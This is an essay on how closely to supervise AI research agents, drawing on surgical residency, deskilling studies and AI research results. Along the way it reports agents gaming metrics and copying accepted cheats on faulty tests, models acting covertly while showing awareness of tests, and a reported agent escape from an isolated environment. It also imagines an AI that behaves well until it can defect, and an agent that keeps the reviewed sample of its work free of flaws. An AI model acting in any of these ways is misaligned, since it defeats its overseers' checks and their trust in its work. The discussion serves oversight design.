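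A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. Even with the best model, somebody had to finish or redo every piece of work, so the time saved depended on how quickly a person could find what was wrong.

The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to review each other's drafts would be a poor substitute for a human editor. This evidence comes from a few tasks at one small organisation, but those tasks resemble ordinary research more closely than a benchmark does.

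### Choosing what to work on

A supervisor who approves research proposals has to decide before there are any results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, counting only scores the researchers felt strongly confident about.

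The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so even Fable 5's score may be due to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

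Human supervisors aren't reliable judges of proposals either. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68% after discussing them and dropping the scores they felt unsure about. A single supervisor who vetoes an agent's ideas will therefore often reject one that an equally qualified colleague would have approved. If a project needs human judgment at this stage, two people who discuss the proposals should do better than one person who reads more closely.

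*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in models' own ideas. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers from 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below the papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. The comparison favours people, because the papers described finished research and the proposals were untried. Even so, a supervisor who skims may overrate a proposal that is presented better than its idea deserves.

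Human ideas added nothing in Chen and colleagues' experiment, likely because the agents could test an idea in half an hour and drop it, so a model's poor choices did little harm. The choice of idea matters much more when a test takes six months and a large computing budget. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to show up only after a model has worked for days, which would make each test far slower.

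Some research never produces a clear result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. They think this could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, because the people reviewing such research also make mistakes and miss errors. They did not measure this, but the low agreement among researchers in TASTE supports their argument.

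Someone who knows the subject well may still miss such errors. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a reasonably successful project at Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well missed that one agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. The team discovered this only by analysing the logs, not by reading the finished work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

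Agents benefit from seeing each other's work, but sharing it can also spread cheating. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents with the shared forum closed 23% of the gap on one fault, compared with 17% for agents without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. The table combines results from several of the experiments.

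| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. If the reviewer caught their cheating at the same rate, it would reject almost all of their work too. The final results would then contain almost no cheating, but about a third of the agents' work would be wasted.

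Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a chat message naming the faulty test reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, so a faulty check can do much more harm than letting one bad result through.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary research, because no agent could pass Vaid's tests honestly. Models also differ a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit was easy to break by handing the work to a fresh agent with only the previous agent's notes. On a new problem, 39% of fresh agents cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% cheated if it hadn't. Starting new sessions often may therefore be a safeguard that takes less work than having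 a person read every submission. Removing rejected work from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

### Which research to watch closely

Close human supervision has the greatest drawbacks in research where a machine can check the result reliably, attempts take few resources and a failed attempt does no damage. Formal mathematics fits this description best, followed by training methods scored on hidden tests, although those scores are noisy and someone should repeat the winning result. Even if working independently doesn't make agents more capable, approving their steps in this kind of work slows it a lot and provides very little protection.

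Supervision protects research most when a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to recognise, and these two cases need different kinds of supervision. If an agent can delete other people's data or stop their experiments, every action should be checked before it happens. On Anthropic's evidence, a machine should usually do the checking, and people should check only the few largest decisions. If the danger is a poor research direction or an unsound safety argument, machines are worse than people at judging the work, so people need to be involved before the money is spent and again before anyone relies on the conclusion.

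Most projects contain both kinds of work. A team developing a way to make chatbots more honest could let agents search for methods all week on isolated computers, with automated monitors and no human approvals. The researchers would decide beforehand what the tests should measure, and afterwards they would read the logs of the winning run and look for dishonesty that the tests missed. The researchers themselves should decide whether to put the method into a product that millions of people use, because no benchmark in these studies can show that it is safe.

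## Whether the surgical argument carries over to AI researchers

Surgeons who want more autonomy for residents argue that residents learn by operating and that attendings find out what residents can do by letting them operate. The argument about learning mostly fails for AI researchers, because a model doesn't get better by working alone. The argument about evidence holds up better, although the evidence can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. Loss of practice is also a danger in AI research, but to the human supervisors.

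### Practice without a patient

A resident who removes a gallbladder may do the next operation a little better. An AI model doesn't change in this way. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets during training, and these stay the same however many tasks it completes. An agent can keep notes, so a correction may help for the rest of a project, but a new copy without the notes will probably repeat the mistake.

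In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) say that comparing AI with medical trainees has an important limit, because an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction. That is true of a model in use, but its developer can add the correction to the data for the next round of training, along with work that nobody supervised.

Independent runs make good training data when a machine can score them reliably and the model succeeds at least occasionally. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt a task many times, then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about 50 solutions without anyone having to read the failures.

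A model learns more from human corrections when its own attempts never succeed. If all 10,000 attempts get the same score, there is no higher-scoring attempt to reinforce, but one worked solution gives the model a successful example. Corrections also help more when the score is unreliable. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheated, and training a model on the highest-scoring runs without removing the cheats could make it cheat more often.

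Neither kind of training requires freedom in real projects. A developer can set practice problems on isolated computers, where a mistake harms nobody. Surgeons can't do this for a whole operation, so residents' practice puts current patients at risk. For AI, most of this conflict between practice and safety disappears, provided the isolation works. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped such an environment.

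When training does improve a model, every copy benefits, so the improvement needed to offset mistakes made in practice can be far smaller than for a surgeon. Suppose practice runs cause 1,000 extra mistakes and the improved model then does ten million tasks. Preventing one mistake in every 10,000 tasks would offset them. But this calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. The benefit also comes from the training, not from the lack of supervision, since runs that a person watched can be training data too.

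### What unsupervised work can show

Supervisors who correct every step never learn what would have happened without them. In surgery, this left one department chairman unable to say whether any of his graduates could operate safely. The same can happen with AI, but it is much easier to avoid, because people can let an agent work without help while a computer records everything it does, then read the record afterwards.

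Researchers can also run an experiment that surgeons can't. They can give the same task to 100 identical copies of a model, have people supervise 50 chosen at random, and compare the results. Random assignment removes confounding by selection. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether a researcher's ideas helped their agents.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave OpenAI models chances to act covertly in more than 180 simulated situations, for example by secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. Anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced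 covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

The o3 model is now well behind the best models, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. Residents also behave better when watched, but a resident being watched is still operating on a real patient. The closest equivalent for AI is to read records of real work, chosen at random after the agent has finished, so that there is no artificial test to detect.

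Even real work may not predict what an agent does when the stakes rise. In the discussion of Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), one contributor imagines an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when given the job of creating its successor. The contributor thinks developers might be able to detect the AI thinking this. If they couldn't, a long record of good work on smaller tasks would not protect them. Graded responsibility works in surgery partly because residents don't do good work for years while planning to cause harm later.

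Even an agent with a clean record may cause serious incidents. If it completes 1,000 tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, using the usual 95% upper confidence limit. At that rate, 100,000 similar tasks would lead to about 300 incidents. A resident's record describes the same person throughout training, but an agent's may soon be out of date because a developer can replace the model within months. Patil and colleagues point out that an AI tool may also get worse without warning after an update, and they want users to verify its performance repeatedly.

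### Who loses the practice

When an attending takes over an operation, the resident loses practice and the attending gains some, whereas a researcher who delegates work to an AI loses practice. This loss matters because people who supervise AI researchers still need to recognise bad research, and many of them learned to do so by doing research themselves.

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software was on only for some dates, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without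 it.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after they started using it, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the extra workload might be responsible, since the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre, 2025). The rise may have been larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how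 long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

The missed growths may also have been the less dangerous ones. After the software arrived, the doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

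| Doctors | Found a growth before AI | Without AI's help, after using it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced, still using AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their experienced doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it. These doctors may have paid the software little attention, in which case they had no reason to lose skill. The trial was too small to rule out a real decline, because the interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

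Together, the two studies are weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill, but the Polish result is more relevant to AI laboratories, where people keep using AI every day. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from noticing that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

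Programming is closer to AI research than surgery is. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

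*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once it was no longer available. They may have asked because they were already struggling, which makes this weaker evidence than the programming trial. Both experiments tested people learning something new, so they are better evidence about how future supervisors will learn than about whether experienced ones forget.

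### What staff at an AI laboratory report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills to write and criticise code, which they need to check AI's work. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like a proposal from a talented junior colleague, with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen.

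These are fears and anecdotes, and the survey didn't test anyone's skill. Most of the staff were still checking carefully then, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Claude has also become much more capable since, which gives people less reason to do the work themselves.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. At that volume, people can't stay in practice just by reviewing all the work.

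Wilmers and colleagues also report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before. In the earlier survey, one employee said that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. If senior researchers learned to judge research by doing junior work, laboratories that hand this work to AI may have fewer good supervisors in ten years. Here the surgical argument carries over, because an organisation saves time now but may have less capable people later. A laboratory could check for this by planting errors in work sent to its reviewers and recording whether they catch fewer each year.

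### Copied errors and bad intent

Because all copies of a model have the same weights, a bad habit can appear in thousands of projects at once, whereas a resident's bad habit harms only that resident's patients. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, gives this as a reason for caution, since the choices of identical copies are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Copies that check each other's work may also share the blind spot that caused the mistake.

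Surgeons who supervise residents worry mostly about lack of skill, but people who supervise AI researchers also have to consider intent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls an agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An unskilled agent makes errors wherever the work is hard, whether or not anyone will check, while a scheming agent would put them where nobody looks and might make none until it had something to gain.

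Some research errors, like some surgical errors, are permanent. If an agent's code draws a graph wrongly, someone can correct it later. But if an agent wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, and a company releases the model's weights because of that, the company can't get them back. A surgical error injures one patient, while a released model could harm many people.

### One hundred results a week

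Suppose AI researchers produce 100 results a week and a person needs two hours to review each one. Reviewing everything takes 200 hours, a full working week for five people. Reviewing a random fifth takes 40 hours, a full week for one person. If 3% of the results are flawed and that person catches every flaw in the results they review, they will catch an average of 0.6 of the three flawed results each week and miss the other 2.4.

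Reviewing the other 80 results would take 160 more hours and catch those 2.4 flaws, or about 67 hours per flaw. That is worthwhile if a missed flaw would ruin a month of several people's work, but not if it would take five hours to fix when someone notices it later.

The calculation changes when the harm from a flaw can't be undone. At 2.4 a week, about 125 flawed results get through each year. If one flaw in 1,000 led to an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster within a year would be about 12%, a risk no laboratory could justify by the hours it saved.

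The reviewer can do much better by choosing which results to read. Suppose ten of the 100 results would be hard to undo if they were wrong. The same 40 hours are enough to review all ten of these and ten of the others:

| What the reviewer reads | Hours a week | Fixable flaws that get through | Permanent flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| A random fifth | 40 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
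| All ten hard-to-undo results and ten others | 40 | 2.4 | 0 |

Choosing by reversibility lets through as many flaws as a random sample does, but none of them are permanent, while a random sample would let through about 12 permanent flaws a year. Choosing this way requires someone to know beforehand which results are hard to undo, and that isn't always obvious. For example, a small piece of test code may later become the basis for a decision to release a model.

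Real reviewers also miss flaws. If they catch only half, reviewing everything still lets 1.5 a week through, or 78 a year. Even full review by one person may not be enough for decisions that can't be undone. For those, the laboratory would do better to add a second, independent check or make the decision reversible, for instance by releasing a model to a few users before publishing its weights.

Errors shared by every copy can make sampling work better or much worse. Suppose the average is 3% because, in three weeks out of 100, every copy misreads the same instruction and all 100 results are wrong. Any 20 results a reviewer reads in those weeks will contain the error, so a reviewer who recognises it can hold back the other 80. But if the reviewer doesn't recognise it, all 100 results get through and appear to confirm one another.

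The calculation fails if the agent has bad intent. An agent that can predict which fifth of the results a person will read can keep those free of flaws, and all three flawed results get through. The reviewer should therefore pick the sample after the work is finished. Even then, the 3% describes only how the agent has behaved so far.

### How far to extend AI's autonomy

Two groups have proposed applying medical entrustment to AI used in medical education rather than in research. Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), would judge an AI tool by its ability, integrity and benevolence before giving it tasks such as screening applications to medical school. Patil and colleagues set out six levels of entrustment, from none to letting AI inform important decisions about students. They rule out letting AI decide admissions or grades without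 review.

Patil and colleagues order their levels by how much damage an unreviewed error would do rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Laboratories could usefully do the same, supervising a script that draws graphs lightly and a verdict that a model is safe closely, even if the same agent wrote both. The surgical EPAs depend more on what the trainee has shown, which is harder to rely on when the trainee is an AI that may recognise a test or be replaced by a new model.

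The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI to do much more safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that people alone may not be able to do enough of it in time, and that there is a real chance of automating it safely, though there are many ways to fail. He would start with experimental research, where results are easier to check, and use it to make progress on the more conceptual problems. The dangers he considers include AI systems that deliberately undermine the research.

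One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* commented that making AI more capable may be easier to automate than making it safe. Developers of more capable AI can measure success by revenue and try again when they fail, while safety researchers must rely on fallible human judgment and might not get a second chance. This is a strong objection to automating both kinds of research at the same pace, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's plan, which begins with the safety work that people can check.

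Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents, which would then work out how to align much more powerful systems. That goal is more achievable than solving the whole alignment problem first. But the handover may be hard to reverse, so it is one of the few decisions that people should check most thoroughly.

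Carlsmith and Clymer want more research done than people have time to do or supervise, so their arguments don't depend on AI improving by working unsupervised. A hospital that lets residents operate because it has too few attendings has a similar reason, and it too would have to show that its patients were safe.

Anthropic's constitution comes closest to graded responsibility. The company expects to give its models more autonomy as its trust in them grows. In the meantime, it wants them not to undermine human oversight, even when they are confident in their own judgment. It considers giving AI high-stakes power that people can't take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. This fits the review example well, because the acceptable level of autonomy depends on whether people can reverse the result. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks its models to behave the same whether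 or not anyone is testing them, but the request isn't evidence that they do.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as well as its freedom (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

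Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Like a resident's examination mark, perplexity may show roughly how able the model is, but not whether it behaves well when nobody is checking. A better criterion is whether people can still monitor the model, because that also depends on the supervisors' abilities.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Two weeks is long enough to examine many thousands of runs and find common faults, but too short to reveal faults that appear only in projects lasting months, or only once the model has real influence over its successor.

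Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as human abilities grow. By the same reasoning, they should tighten the limits if researchers who delegate most of their work become worse at checking it.
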